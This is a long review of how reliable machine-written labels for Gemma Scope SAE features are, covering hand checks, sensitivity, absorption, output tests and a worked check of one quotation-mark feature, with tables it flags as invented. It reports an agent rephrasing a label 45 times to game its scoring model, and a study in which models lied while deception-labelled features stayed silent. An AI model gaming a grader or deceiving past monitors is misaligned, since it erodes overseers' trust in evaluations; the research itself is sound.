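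When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score and chose features only by the posts they fired on, steering got only slightly worse. This seems to conflict with Arad and colleagues' conclusion that what a feature fires on is a poor guide to how well it will steer. The two results may involve different kinds of features. A feature that fires on "primary" and little else is tied to a single word, but one that fires throughout posts about baseball is probably tracking the subject, and the model may use it to stay on that subject. Neither paper tests this explanation. SAE-A in AxBench also selected features by what they fire on, with no benefit, although its target concepts were the old labels.

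These good results come from the best 50 matches per forum, so they don't show that a typical Gemma Scope feature steers well once relabelled. The method also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different collection of SAEs. But the judge made mistakes that would have lowered the scores. With a "cavalry" feature, the model explained the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat" by talking about a hungry horse, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. With an ornithology feature, the model described Walt Disney as a plain, mousey-looking bird with thrushes for parents, and the judge again gave it 0.

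Steering with one well-labelled feature may not be enough, because feature splitting spreads one concept over several similar features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with about a hundred features at once, chosen by how differently they behaved on good and bad example outputs. Replacing half of the top hundred with random features from slightly further down the ranking sometimes worked better. They then added features whose directions were close to those of the top ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the largest gain was in making text less toxic, where the success rate rose from 71.3% to 75.5%. No other gain on that model was more than 2 percentage points.

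## How often are the labels wrong, and in what ways?

Two researchers checked 50 machine-written labels for Gemma Scope features by hand and found faults in 19 (38%), though only 2 were factually wrong. The other 17 were too broad or too narrow, described a feature's input when its role was in the output, or were hard to read. Some faults come from the labelling method and others from the dictionary, since no label can be both short and accurate when a feature follows no simple pattern.

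### Fifty labels, checked by hand

Parkhamchuk and Payne did this check in the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. They took the first 50 features of the 16K residual-stream dictionary at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The features are in no meaningful order, so the first 50 should be about as good as a random sample. The labels came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rather than from Neuronpedia's pages. Haiku wrote them with EleutherAI's Delphi software, using activations from 30 million tokens of text.

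A label passed only if it covered most of the feature's activations, took no more than two short sentences, allowed for edge cases and weak activations, had a clear scope, and mentioned any clear effect on the model's output.

| Fault | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | feature 20: long lists of tokens that miss a pattern at paragraph breaks |
| Describes only the input of an output-centric feature | 7 | feature 11: fires where a word related to applications is likely to come next |
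| False | 2 | feature 36: "short substrings", when the feature fires on tokens ending in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | feature 44: 89 words about times and dates in event announcements |

The other false label was for feature 6. Delphi's label was about the preposition "on", but the feature responds to nouns about television, perhaps because "on TV" is a common phrase. The mistake about "u" has a different cause. Language models read tokens rather than letters, and Parkhamchuk and Payne note that current models struggle to spot spelling patterns from a few examples.

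The 38% is imprecise because it comes from only 50 features. Its 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 52%, and the interval for false labels alone is about 1% to 13%. Parkhamchuk and Payne also set the conditions and judged the labels themselves, so other raters might get a different total. Delphi doesn't show the labelling model which tokens a feature promotes, so its labels had little chance of meeting the condition about output. Neuronpedia's newer methods do show those tokens, and their labels may fail that condition less often.

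### Why careful human labels scored worst

Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent to try to write better labels. The agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, test its own sentences on the feature, steer the model and revise its label. Human interpretability researchers also wrote labels, using Neuronpedia's pages, test box and steering tool. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored all three sets of labels on 27 features, using detection (picking the passages on which the feature fires), fuzzing (judging highlighted tokens) and a third score that compares embeddings.

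| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average | Features won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

In their summary, Parkhamchuk and Payne report 58% for the humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. The humans did clearly worse, but these figures exaggerate the gap because the 58% is a detection score and the other two are averages.

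A low score doesn't always mean a bad label. For Feature 1, Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection, while the human label scored 59%. The human label also covered "thus far" and "to date", and specified which word in each phrase activates the feature. Any passage that fits Delphi's label also fits the human one, and few random passages contain the extra phrases, so the two should have scored about the same. The longer description probably made the scoring model less accurate.

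Human labels also lost points for describing weak activations. A person who looks beyond the top examples finds exceptions and adds qualifications, which make the label harder for the scoring model to apply. The researchers labeled feature 7 as grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The label held up when they tested it by hand, but it scored 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing, both worse than guessing. Human labels could also lose points for describing a feature's output instead of its input. The human label for feature 11 described an upcoming word related to applications and scored 55% on detection, while Delphi's description of the input scored 85.5%.

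The agent also tailored its labels to the scoring model. In one run it tested four theories about feature 7 over five rounds, then rephrased the label 45 times to try to raise the score by 2%. It rarely used its steering tool, which couldn't raise the score. Parkhamchuk and Payne thought the agent's labels were better on features where Delphi had failed, but the agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature. Labelling all 16,384 features in this dictionary would cost about $6,400 to $28,000 at that rate, compared with about $3 at the price Paulo and colleagues reported for ordinary labelling.

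Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that scores may have hit a ceiling because many features have no clean one-sentence description. They call the poor human results weak evidence for this, but a scoring model that handles detailed labels badly would explain those results at least as well. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent, so neither had reached the ceiling.

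Their breakdown by type of feature supports the idea better. It groups features by the share of their total activation that falls on a single token:

| Share on the most common token | Features | Human | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 5 | 70.0% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 20% to 50% | 12 | 70.2% | 83.1% | 87.2% |
| 10% to 20% | 5 | 67.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| under 10% | 5 | 59.5% | 74.2% | 76.2% |

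All three kinds of label did worst on the features that spread over many tokens. However, three of the four groups have only five features each. A diffuse pattern could also be hard for the scoring model to apply even if the label describes it correctly.

### Strong activations look cleaner than weak ones

Labels often go wrong because the labelling model reads unusual examples. Parkhamchuk and Payne report that the top activations tend to fit one coherent pattern, while the weaker ones, over 98% of the total, are much noisier. The layer 16 density feature fired on about 18,000 tokens in Neuronpedia's sample, so a label written from its top 20 examples would be based on about 0.1% of those tokens.

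Sometimes the weaker activations reflect a looser version of the same idea. *Self-explaining SAE features*, a 2024 study of the original Gemma 2B, describes a feature that fires most strongly on "compile" and weakly on some of its synonyms. Neuronpedia's label correctly included the word but left out the broader meaning.

The study tried to get labels from Gemma itself. The researchers asked Gemma for the meaning of the word "X", but replaced the activation on "X" with the feature's direction. They then compared Gemma's answers with Neuronpedia's labels and reviewed 100 features on which a judging model had found that the two disagreed. They did this twice, with a stricter standard for Gemma's answers the second time.

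| Neuronpedia's label | Lenient review | Strict review |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 44 | 60 |
| Wrong | 48 | 35 |
| Feature hard to interpret | 8 | 5 |

Reviewers counted 16 more of Neuronpedia's labels as right in the second review than in the first, although the labels were the same and the standard had changed only for the self-explanations. Any error rate that depends on one team's judgement, including Parkhamchuk and Payne's 38%, could shift by a similar amount.

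The 100 features also overrepresent bad labels, because the researchers chose features on which the two methods disagreed. The methods agreed on about 51% of features. If Neuronpedia's label was right whenever they agreed, roughly 17% to 24% of all the labels in the comparison were wrong. These labels predate Gemma Scope, and GPT-3.5 wrote them from only a few top examples, so newer labels should be better.

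### Features that don't fire when they should

A label can correctly describe every example on a feature's page and still mislead, because the page shows only text on which the feature fires. Someone who reads the label "harmful requests" may assume that the feature fires on all harmful requests, when it might fire on half of them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of texts fitting its label on which it fires. Parkhamchuk and Payne use the word more loosely, for labels that are too broad or too narrow.

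If a sensitivity test uses a text that fits a feature's label and the feature doesn't fire, either the feature or the label could be at fault. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this problem by not using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short snippets on which it fires. They chose the ten on which it fires most strongly and drew the other five from across the range, with a preference for strong ones. From these, GPT-4.1 mini wrote ten new texts of the same kind. For a watermelon feature, it might write about someone who craved watermelon during pregnancy. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the ten new texts on which it fires.

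Their main test used a dictionary of 1 million features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Parkhamchuk and Payne cite this study as finding that most interpretable features have poor sensitivity, which is inconsistent with these numbers.

Some of the features in the 6% are there by chance, since a feature that fires on 70% of fitting texts has a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. But the study also left out many features that might have done worse. Tian and colleagues kept a feature only if it fired often enough to supply 15 examples from 2 million tokens, and if it still fired on at least 90% of its examples after they cut the text to ten tokens on either side. These requirements removed rare features and those that need longer context,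 excluding 51% of the features in Gemma Scope dictionaries of 65,000 features and 79% in those of 1 million.

Human raters checked whether the new texts resembled the old ones by comparing 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with examples that had activated it. The raters didn't know which kind they were looking at. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% for real examples of the same feature. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. So the failures are mostly due to the features rather than poorly matched texts, though raters could have missed a subtle difference that the feature responds to.

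Average sensitivity was lower in wider dictionaries, falling from 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 for those with 1 million. It was somewhat higher in dictionaries with more active features per token. Tian and colleagues found the same decline with width in a second collection of smaller SAEs of seven designs, including the Matryoshka design that Google DeepMind adopted for Gemma Scope 2.

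### How a specific feature takes over from a general one

One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, in which a specific feature fires instead of a general one, leaving seemingly arbitrary gaps in when the general feature fires. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known.

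Feature 6510 in the 16K dictionary at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B seems to fire on words that start with S. It doesn't fire on "short", but feature 1085, which responds to "short" in various forms, does. The model still represents the first letter, because feature 1085's direction also points slightly towards "starts with S". Feature 1085 points that way only about a fifth as much as feature 6510 does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount.

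Chanin and colleagues tested this by giving the model a few words with their first letters, asking for the first letter of "short", and measuring how strongly it favoured S over the other letters. Removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect of any feature. After they took out the part of its direction that encoded "starts with S", removing the rest had little effect.

They also proved in a simplified setting that training rewards absorption. Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{t}$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The model's activation is $\mathbf{s}$ on most S words and $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$ on "short". An SAE can represent this with two features, whose degree of absorption $\delta$ can be anything from 0 to 1:

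| | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| General feature | $\mathbf{s} - \delta\mathbf{t}$ | $\mathbf{s}$ |
| Specific feature | $\mathbf{t}$ | $\mathbf{t} + \delta\mathbf{s}$ |

On "short", the general feature fires at strength $1 - \delta$ and the specific one at strength 1. The decoder adds them up:

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{s} + (\mathbf{t} + \delta\mathbf{s}) = \mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$$

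The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of $\delta$, so reconstruction error can't discourage absorption. But the total strength is $2 - \delta$, which is lowest when $\delta = 1$ and the general feature is inactive. An SAE trained with a penalty on total strength will therefore move towards complete absorption. Gemma Scope's training loss instead adds $\lambda$ for each active feature. The penalty for "short" is then $2\lambda$ when both features are active and $\lambda$ when the general one is inactive, so full absorption again gives the lowest penalty.

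Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including all the Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with 16K and 65K features. To measure it, they trained a classifier on the model's activations to recognise each first letter. They then looked for words that the classifier got right but the letter features missed, and counted a case as absorption only if one other feature clearly supplied the missing information. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs.

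This count is probably too low because it leaves out cases where several features together take over from the general feature, or where the general feature still fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the first letter's information to the end of the prompt. The study therefore can't measure absorption at layer 20, where Parkhamchuk and Payne checked their labels. The rate for first letters also doesn't carry over to subjects such as deception or bias, where it is much harder to list every case in which a feature should fire.

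The label "words that start with S" is wrong about "short", because the feature doesn't fire on that word. Rewording the label can't fix this, since an accurate label would have to list every exception. The examples on a feature's page don't show the exceptions, because a word on which the feature never fires can't appear there.

### Labels that describe the wrong end

A label can also correctly describe the text that activates a feature but give no idea of the feature's effect on the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that fires mainly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war when amplified. The two concepts are related, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", but a label based on the activating text would probably mention only business.

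Their study tested Neuronpedia's own Gemma Scope labels. They sampled 4,160 features, 40 from each of 104 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. The dictionaries covered the residual stream and the MLP output in every layer, at widths of 16K and 65K. In addition to using the existing labels, the researchers had GPT-4o mini write new ones from other evidence.

For the input test, Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a label and had it write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. They recorded the feature's highest activation in each sentence. The label passed if the average of these activations was higher for the first five sentences.

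For the output test, the researchers had Gemma continue phrases such as "I think" while they amplified the feature at four strengths. They did the same with two random features. A judging model then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Evidence for the label | Residual, input | Residual, output | MLP, input | MLP, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
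| Top activations (Neuronpedia's labels) | 56.6% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 35.1% |
| Top logits | 50.1% | 56.5% | 20.9% | 37.2% |
| Tokens that change most when the feature is amplified | 44.7% | 54.9% | 22.3% | 40.3% |
| All three together | 66.6% | 64.9% | 55.7% | 48.7% |

About 43% of Neuronpedia's residual-stream labels failed the input test, meaning that sentences written to fit the label activated the feature no more than unrelated sentences did. A label can fail without being false, since the feature may need more context than one sentence, or Gemini may have written poor sentences. But the sample is over 80 times the size of Parkhamchuk and Payne's, and the test doesn't depend on a person's opinion of the label.

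The output results were worse. If the judge recognised the right texts in some cases and guessed in the rest, a score of 49.2% means it recognised them only about 24% of the time. For MLP features, Neuronpedia's labels did no better than guessing, within the margin of error. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features may be harder to steer with, because each MLP changes the residual stream only gradually. They also describe the output test as fairly noisy.

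Labels based on the top logits did better on the output test but worse on the input test, and they took much less compute to produce because the model doesn't have to process any text. Labels based on all the evidence did better on both tests. Lin's newer labelling method for Neuronpedia also uses both input and output evidence.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared labels from top activations with labels from top logits for 100 Gemma Scope features, half from the residual stream and half from MLPs. The two labels were similar for 41. For 23, they described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the top logits suggested a broader concept. For the remaining 13, the labels had no clear connection. One MLP feature in layer 19 had a label about notable places, organisations and events, while its top logits suggested self-reflection and purpose. The comparison used only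 labels that had passed both tests, so it is weak evidence of how often labels disagree across a whole dictionary.

The top logits can also help with features that have no examples. In some Gemma 2 dictionaries, up to 29% of features were "dead", meaning they never fired in Neuronpedia's sample. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these and tried to activate them with texts based on the tokens they promote or suppress. They succeeded with 62% of the residual-stream features and 9.1% of the MLP features. Usually, a single token after the beginning-of-text marker was enough. But they tried about 1,600 texts per feature and counted any activation as success, so some of these features may have fired by accident rather than on something they usually detect.

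### Features with several meanings

SAEs are supposed to separate the unrelated meanings that a polysemantic neuron mixes together, but some features still seem to have more than one meaning. *Self-explaining SAE features* describes one feature in the original Gemma 2B as "Sara" and "trace". The paper's method couldn't explain this feature. A short label for such a feature has to leave out one of the meanings or replace both with something vague, such as "names and terms".

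None of these studies measured how common such features are. Parkhamchuk and Payne have no separate category for them, so a label that covers only one of several meanings would probably count as too narrow. It can also be hard to decide whether a feature has several meanings or a single odd one. The agent first hypothesized that feature 7 was polysemantic, while the human researchers gave it one description, grammatical words in nonstandard uses.

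### Is the label at fault, or the feature?

For the more common features, the evidence suggests that the failures come mainly from the labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues raised the pass rate on the input test from 56.6% to 66.9% by giving the same labelling model the top logits as well as the top activations. The dictionaries and the test stayed the same, so about 10 of the 43 percentage points of failure came from the labelling model's limited input.

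Low sensitivity probably explains little of the rest. Suppose a feature fires on only half of the texts that fit its meaning. With a perfect label, it would still have a 97% chance of firing on at least one of the five sentences, which is usually enough to pass. Only 6% of Tian and colleagues' interpretable features had a sensitivity as low as one half. They also found that adding machine-written labels to the prompt made GPT-4.1 mini's texts less likely to activate the feature. After inspecting samples, they attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

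This reasoning applies only to features that passed Tian and colleagues' filters, about half of those in the 65K dictionaries and a fifth of those in the 1M ones. The excluded features fire rarely or depend on longer context, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues' random sample must have included many of them. Nobody has tested whether the faults in these cases lie in the label or in the feature itself. The input test can also easily miss absorption, because a general feature passes if it fires on a few typical sentences, however many exceptions it has.

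In Parkhamchuk and Payne's sample, better labelling could in principle have fixed at least 12 of the 19 faulty labels. Of these, seven needed a description of the output, two needed correcting and three needed clearer or shorter wording. Better labelling might or might not have fixed the other seven, which were too broad or too narrow. Their results therefore support improving the labels more strongly than their suggested ceiling does, although they don't show how to fix labels reliably for millions of features.

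### Research that relied on hosted labels

People who choose a feature by its label and get no useful result have little reason to publish that, so published cases don't reliably show how often this happens. The clearest effect on a published result is in AxBench, where SAEs scored low partly because some features didn't match their Neuronpedia labels.

*Self-explaining SAE features* used Neuronpedia's labels for the older Gemma 2B as the standard in an automated test of its own method. The paper then reviewed the 100 disagreements and found 20 to 33 cases, depending on the review, in which its method was right and Neuronpedia's label was wrong. Without that review, it would have counted those wrong labels as errors in its method.

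Wrong labels matter more in safety research, because someone might rely on a label to detect dangerous behaviour. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Chawla and colleagues (2025) induced language models to lie by giving them goals that lying would help them reach. Features with automatic labels about deception rarely fired while the models lied. This is a reason for caution about automatic labels in general, not a documented error on a particular Gemma page. One would also expect this result if those features respond to text about deception, because a convincing lie need not mention deception.

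## How can a user check a label?

A user can check a label by typing in new text, including text that almost fits the label, to see where the feature fires. The user can then steer with the feature in both directions. A published score is a reasonable place to start, but a label can score well and still fit many other features equally well.

### What a high score leaves open

Scores on Neuronpedia go up to 100, and clicking on one shows how the scoring was done. A high score means that the label predicts where the feature fires, but the same label may also fit other features.

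McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that researchers had labelled by hand in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. They used only 235 different labels and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". Overall, 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other.

Detection can miss this problem because it usually compares passages where the feature fires with random ones. Suppose one feature fires on text about training dogs, another on text about pet dogs, and both are labeled "dogs". Random passages seldom mention dogs, so the label would score well for both features, but a user couldn't use it to tell them apart. Real labels can be just as hard to distinguish. Neuronpedia labels feature 1008 in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B "references to dogs in various contexts" and feature 16155 in layer 16 "references to dogs and associated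 activities or characteristics". A third Gemma feature on Neuronpedia has five labels, including "references to dog behavior and interactions" and "dog walking accessories".

McCann's remedy is a discrimination score, which compares a feature with neighbours that fire on much the same texts. The scoring model receives the feature's label and two texts, one that activates only this feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and picks the text that better fits the label. The label "dogs" would score about 50% on the two invented features, which is no better than guessing. With eight neighbours and four pairs of texts for each, McCann estimates that this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as detection.

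A proposal that takes less compute divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label, which would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to about 0.009. That seems too harsh, because the label may be accurate. The penalty would also be easy to avoid by changing a word in the label.

The 82.1% figure probably overstates how often features share a label in a typical dictionary. Fifteen labels, all about singular, plural or gender, cover 45% of the features, so the researchers evidently focused on grammar. Some repetition is also harmless, since 60 of the 106 reused labels appear in more than one layer, where near-duplicate features are expected. Repetition within one layer is harder to justify. For example, ten features at a single site are labelled "she".

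McCann did not test machine-written labels but expects them to collide at least as often. They might not match word for word, because many are longer than this sample's three-word average. The two dog labels differ in wording but still don't help a user tell the features apart.

### Four measures instead of one

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, score a label in four ways, each of which can expose a different fault.

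| Measure | Test | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Do texts written from the label activate the feature more than ordinary sentences do? | The label is wrong or not specific enough |
| Responsiveness | Among ordinary sentences, do those that fit the label activate it more than those that don't? | The label doesn't track the feature |
| Purity | Do the strongest activations fall on sentences that fit? | The feature also responds to other things |
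| Faithfulness | Does changing the feature's strength make the model write about the concept? | The label doesn't describe an effect on the output |

One feature in the study fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but it was labeled "belt". The label scored high on responsiveness and purity because the sentences that activated the feature contained the word. It scored low on clarity because most sentences about belts don't use the expression. A user who only reads the examples on a page could easily miss this fault.

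If $p$ is the chance that a text written from the label activates the feature more strongly than an ordinary sentence, then

$$\text{clarity} = |2p - 1|$$

Guessing gives a score of 0 and perfect separation gives 1. Responsiveness uses the same formula on ordinary sentences that GPT-4o mini has rated for the concept. For purity, the software ranks those sentences by activation. At each sentence that fits the concept, it calculates the share of sentences up to that point that fit. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first and third of three sentences fit, the shares are 1 and 2/3, so the purity is 0.83.

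For faithfulness, the model continues ordinary sentences with the feature at several strengths. If $R_0$ is the share of continuations that contain the concept with the feature set to zero, and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

For example, a rise from 4% to 24% gives a score of 0.21. Because the formula takes the best result from several strengths, a feature with no effect can score slightly above zero by chance. The test also doesn't check whether the text still makes sense.

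Puri and colleagues ran the tests on 1,000 random features or neurons at a time from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. They scored Neuronpedia's labels and new ones of their own:

| Labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia's, 16K dictionary | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| Neuronpedia's, 65K dictionary | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| New, 16K dictionary | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
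| New, 65K dictionary | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| New, single neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

A clarity of 0.43 means that a text written from Neuronpedia's label activated the feature more strongly than an ordinary sentence did about 72% of the time. The new labels did better, so the old labels were part of the problem. But Puri and colleagues had used FADE to improve their labelling prompt on this same layer, which gave their labels an advantage.

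Surprisingly, the labels for single neurons had higher clarity than those for SAE features. Puri and colleagues think this is because SAE features are more specific and so need more precise descriptions. The clarity measure may also favour neurons because they respond at least slightly to almost any text. An SAE feature's activation is zero on text that nearly matches what it detects, just as it is on unrelated text. The faithfulness scores for neurons and features aren't comparable, because the test multiplies a neuron's current activation but a feature's highest known activation.

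FADE also gives a reason to distrust a single score. Puri and colleagues took neuron labels for a Llama model and selected the top 10% by simulation score. These labels were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity.

### When every label scored near chance

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, reports an attempt to get better labels from natural language autoencoders (NLAs). These are Anthropic models that describe another model's activation on a token in ordinary text.

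The author took 40 random features from a 262K dictionary at layer 41 of the Gemma 3 27B chat model. In each feature's top five examples, the author cut off the text at the token with the highest activation and had an NLA describe the model's activation there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned the five descriptions into a label and, for comparison, wrote another label directly from the same five examples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored both sets of labels by detection and fuzzing on the sixth to fifteenth examples.

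Both kinds of label scored close to chance. In a third test, which compared embeddings, about 40% of labels were closer to texts where the feature didn't fire than to texts where it did.

For instance, the top three examples for feature 62551 were about selling on Redbubble, a print-on-demand website, and the ordinary label mentioned Redbubble. The NLA-based label was about e-commerce in general, which also covered the fourth example, from a honey seller's site. Neither label fitted the seventh example, a software release note, or the eighth, which was about an Indian bandit.

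The author concluded that five top examples were too few to represent weaker activations. That may be right, but the near-chance scores for the ordinary labels are still surprising, because similar labels averaged 85% on detection in Parkhamchuk and Payne's comparison, though those labels were for a smaller model and dictionary and drew on a wider range of examples. A fault in the scoring could also explain the result. Because every method scored near chance, the experiment can't show whether NLA descriptions are as good a basis for labels as the examples.

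The author was looking for the label with the highest score but came to think that the right label depends on its use. People who trace circuits often need to know only whether a feature represents something in the input or something about to appear in the output, so "say a capital" can be a useful label for them whatever its detection score. The author also noticed that Anthropic's work on attribution graphs reported no label scores.

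The post proposes sorting features before labelling them. A cheap method would label those with a clear pattern just before or just after the peak, a stronger model would label those whose pattern appears only in the whole passage, and people would label the rest. The author hasn't tested this.

### Checking one feature: start with the page

Feature 15383 in the 16K residual-stream dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B is a good one to check because it has conflicting labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o mini labeled it "expressions of measurement or evaluation in the context of achievements or performance", while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labeled it "opening quotation marks".

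The top logits support the second label. All ten are quotation marks or contain one, including German, French and Japanese forms, and the highest value is 2.96. The logits don't show when the feature fires, but it more likely fires just before an opening quotation mark than on one, because a second mark rarely follows immediately. GPT-4o mini may have described the words that happened to come before quotations.

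That suggests testing the more precise label "an opening quotation mark is likely to come next". It can also be unclear which token other features activate on. For example, Neuronpedia labels feature 454 in the same dictionary both "maximum or max" and "Tokens followed by 'max' and its variants". The first label puts the activation on the word itself, and the second puts it on the token before.

The user can then find the peak token in each strong example and see what follows it. The new label is wrong if the peak is usually on the mark, but if it is usually on the word before, the examples support the label for strong activations only.

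Looking for the pattern with the label hidden helps, because almost any example can seem to fit once the reader knows what to expect. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, mixed four passages on which a feature fired with one on which it didn't and tried to spot the odd one out. On 105 features from a small language model, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy rose to 78% for the strongest activations and fell for weaker ones but stayed well above chance, so weak activations are still evidence about what a feature means. But someone who can spot the odd one out may still describe the pattern badly, so this tests the feature more than its label.

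The user can find weak activations by pasting ordinary articles, stories and code into the test box. Feature 15383 fires on 0.550% of tokens in Neuronpedia's sample, so 5,500 tokens of similar text should contain about 30 activations. The user should mark the places that fit the label before looking at the activations.

**All the test results from here on are invented.** Suppose the 30 activations divide like this:

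| Strength | Activations | Fit "a quotation is likely to start next" |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest third | 10 | 10 |
| Middle third | 10 | 7 |
| Weakest third | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 21 |

Of the 30 activations, 21 (70%) fit the label, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 83%. The interval should be wider if many of the activations come from the same article. Someone who read only the strong examples would have thought the label was perfect. If the nine exceptions share a second pattern, such as the start of a title in italics, a broader label would be better.

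### Write texts that should and shouldn't work

The articles can't show how often the feature fails to fire when it should, unless they happen to contain many quotations. To test this, the user writes texts that fit the label. These should include speech, titles, words used ironically and quotations in other languages, because absorption may stop the feature from firing on some of these. A language model given only the label can write some of the texts without copying the examples on the page.

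The user also needs near misses, which resemble the texts that fit the label but shouldn't activate the feature. Each text in this test ends at the token of interest, and the user considers only the activation on that token.

| The text stops | Example | Texts | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before a likely quotation | "The mayor told reporters," | 20 | 16 |
| Before speech without quotation marks | "The mayor told reporters that" | 10 | 1 |
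| On an opening quotation mark | the first example plus the mark | 10 | 1 |
| On a closing quotation mark | a finished quotation | 10 | 0 |
| On praise or a measurement | "Sales rose by a remarkable 40%" | 10 | 2 |

The feature fires on 16 of the 20 fitting texts (80%, with an interval of about 58% to 92%). The near misses are evidence against both of the site's labels if "opening quotation marks" means that the feature fires on the mark. They also make it unlikely that the feature simply responds to reported speech.

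The four misses may be more useful than the percentage. If all four are quotations in Japanese, the label should probably include that limit. If they have nothing in common, absorption may be the cause.

This table gives an unreliable estimate of how many activations fit the label, because the result depends on how many near misses the user chose to test. The feature fired on 16 fitting texts and four near misses, which gives 80%. With twice as many near misses and the same firing rate, the same feature would get 16 out of 24, or 67%. The ordinary articles give a better estimate because the user didn't choose how many near misses they contain.

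These tests also can't show that the feature is the only one of its kind. The user can run texts that fit the label through the site's token search to find other features in the dictionary that fire on the same tokens. Texts on which only one of these features fires may show how they differ.

### Steer in both directions

The user can then test whether the feature affects what the model writes. If it does, adding it should produce quotation marks where they're unusual, and subtracting it should remove them where they're expected. One request to Neuronpedia's API returns both the normal and the steered text, so a short script can collect enough continuations to compare how often quotation marks appear. The user should first choose the steering strength on other prompts, and should repeat the test with a random feature at the same strength.

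| Prompt and change | Normal | This feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The weather on Monday", feature added | 1 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| "The mayor told reporters,", feature subtracted | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Each count is the number of continuations that contain a quotation. The random feature barely changes the counts, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

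Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* similarly uses subtraction to test whether two supposed steps in a model's reasoning affect its answer. But to find out whether the model normally relies on the feature, a researcher would have to clamp it to zero instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Even then, a small effect might mean that other features can have the same function.

Steering can't show whether the label correctly describes when the feature fires, so a failure here wouldn't have undone the earlier results.

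### How much checking is enough?

An unchecked label is good enough for deciding which search results to open. Before describing the feature to anyone else, a user should at least read some passages that activate it weakly and test a few that almost fit the label.

The invented results would justify saying that feature 15383 often fires before quotations and promotes them. It would still be unreliable for counting quotations, because it misses about a fifth of the fitting texts and 30% of its activations are on something else. Ignoring weak activations would remove many false alarms but also miss more quotations, so the user would have to measure both shares again at the new threshold. If the user only wants to steer the model, the input tests matter much less, and the user should check how steering with the feature changes the model's output on the prompts they care about.

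For a claim in a paper, readers should also be able to find the exact feature and SAE, see the test texts and counts, and compare the results with those for similar and random features. If the researchers changed the label after seeing the results, as in this example, they should test the new wording on texts they haven't used before.

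## Which hypotheses came from browsing Gemma features, and did they hold up?

Few published hypotheses about Gemma clearly began with browsing feature pages. In the most detailed study, the researchers found their features by scoring every feature in the downloaded dictionaries, and their main claim held up when they changed the model. Others used Neuronpedia's labels or examples to look for a model's hidden knowledge or for faults in a dataset. Several of their guesses were right, but simpler methods usually did at least as well.

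### Features for names the model recognises

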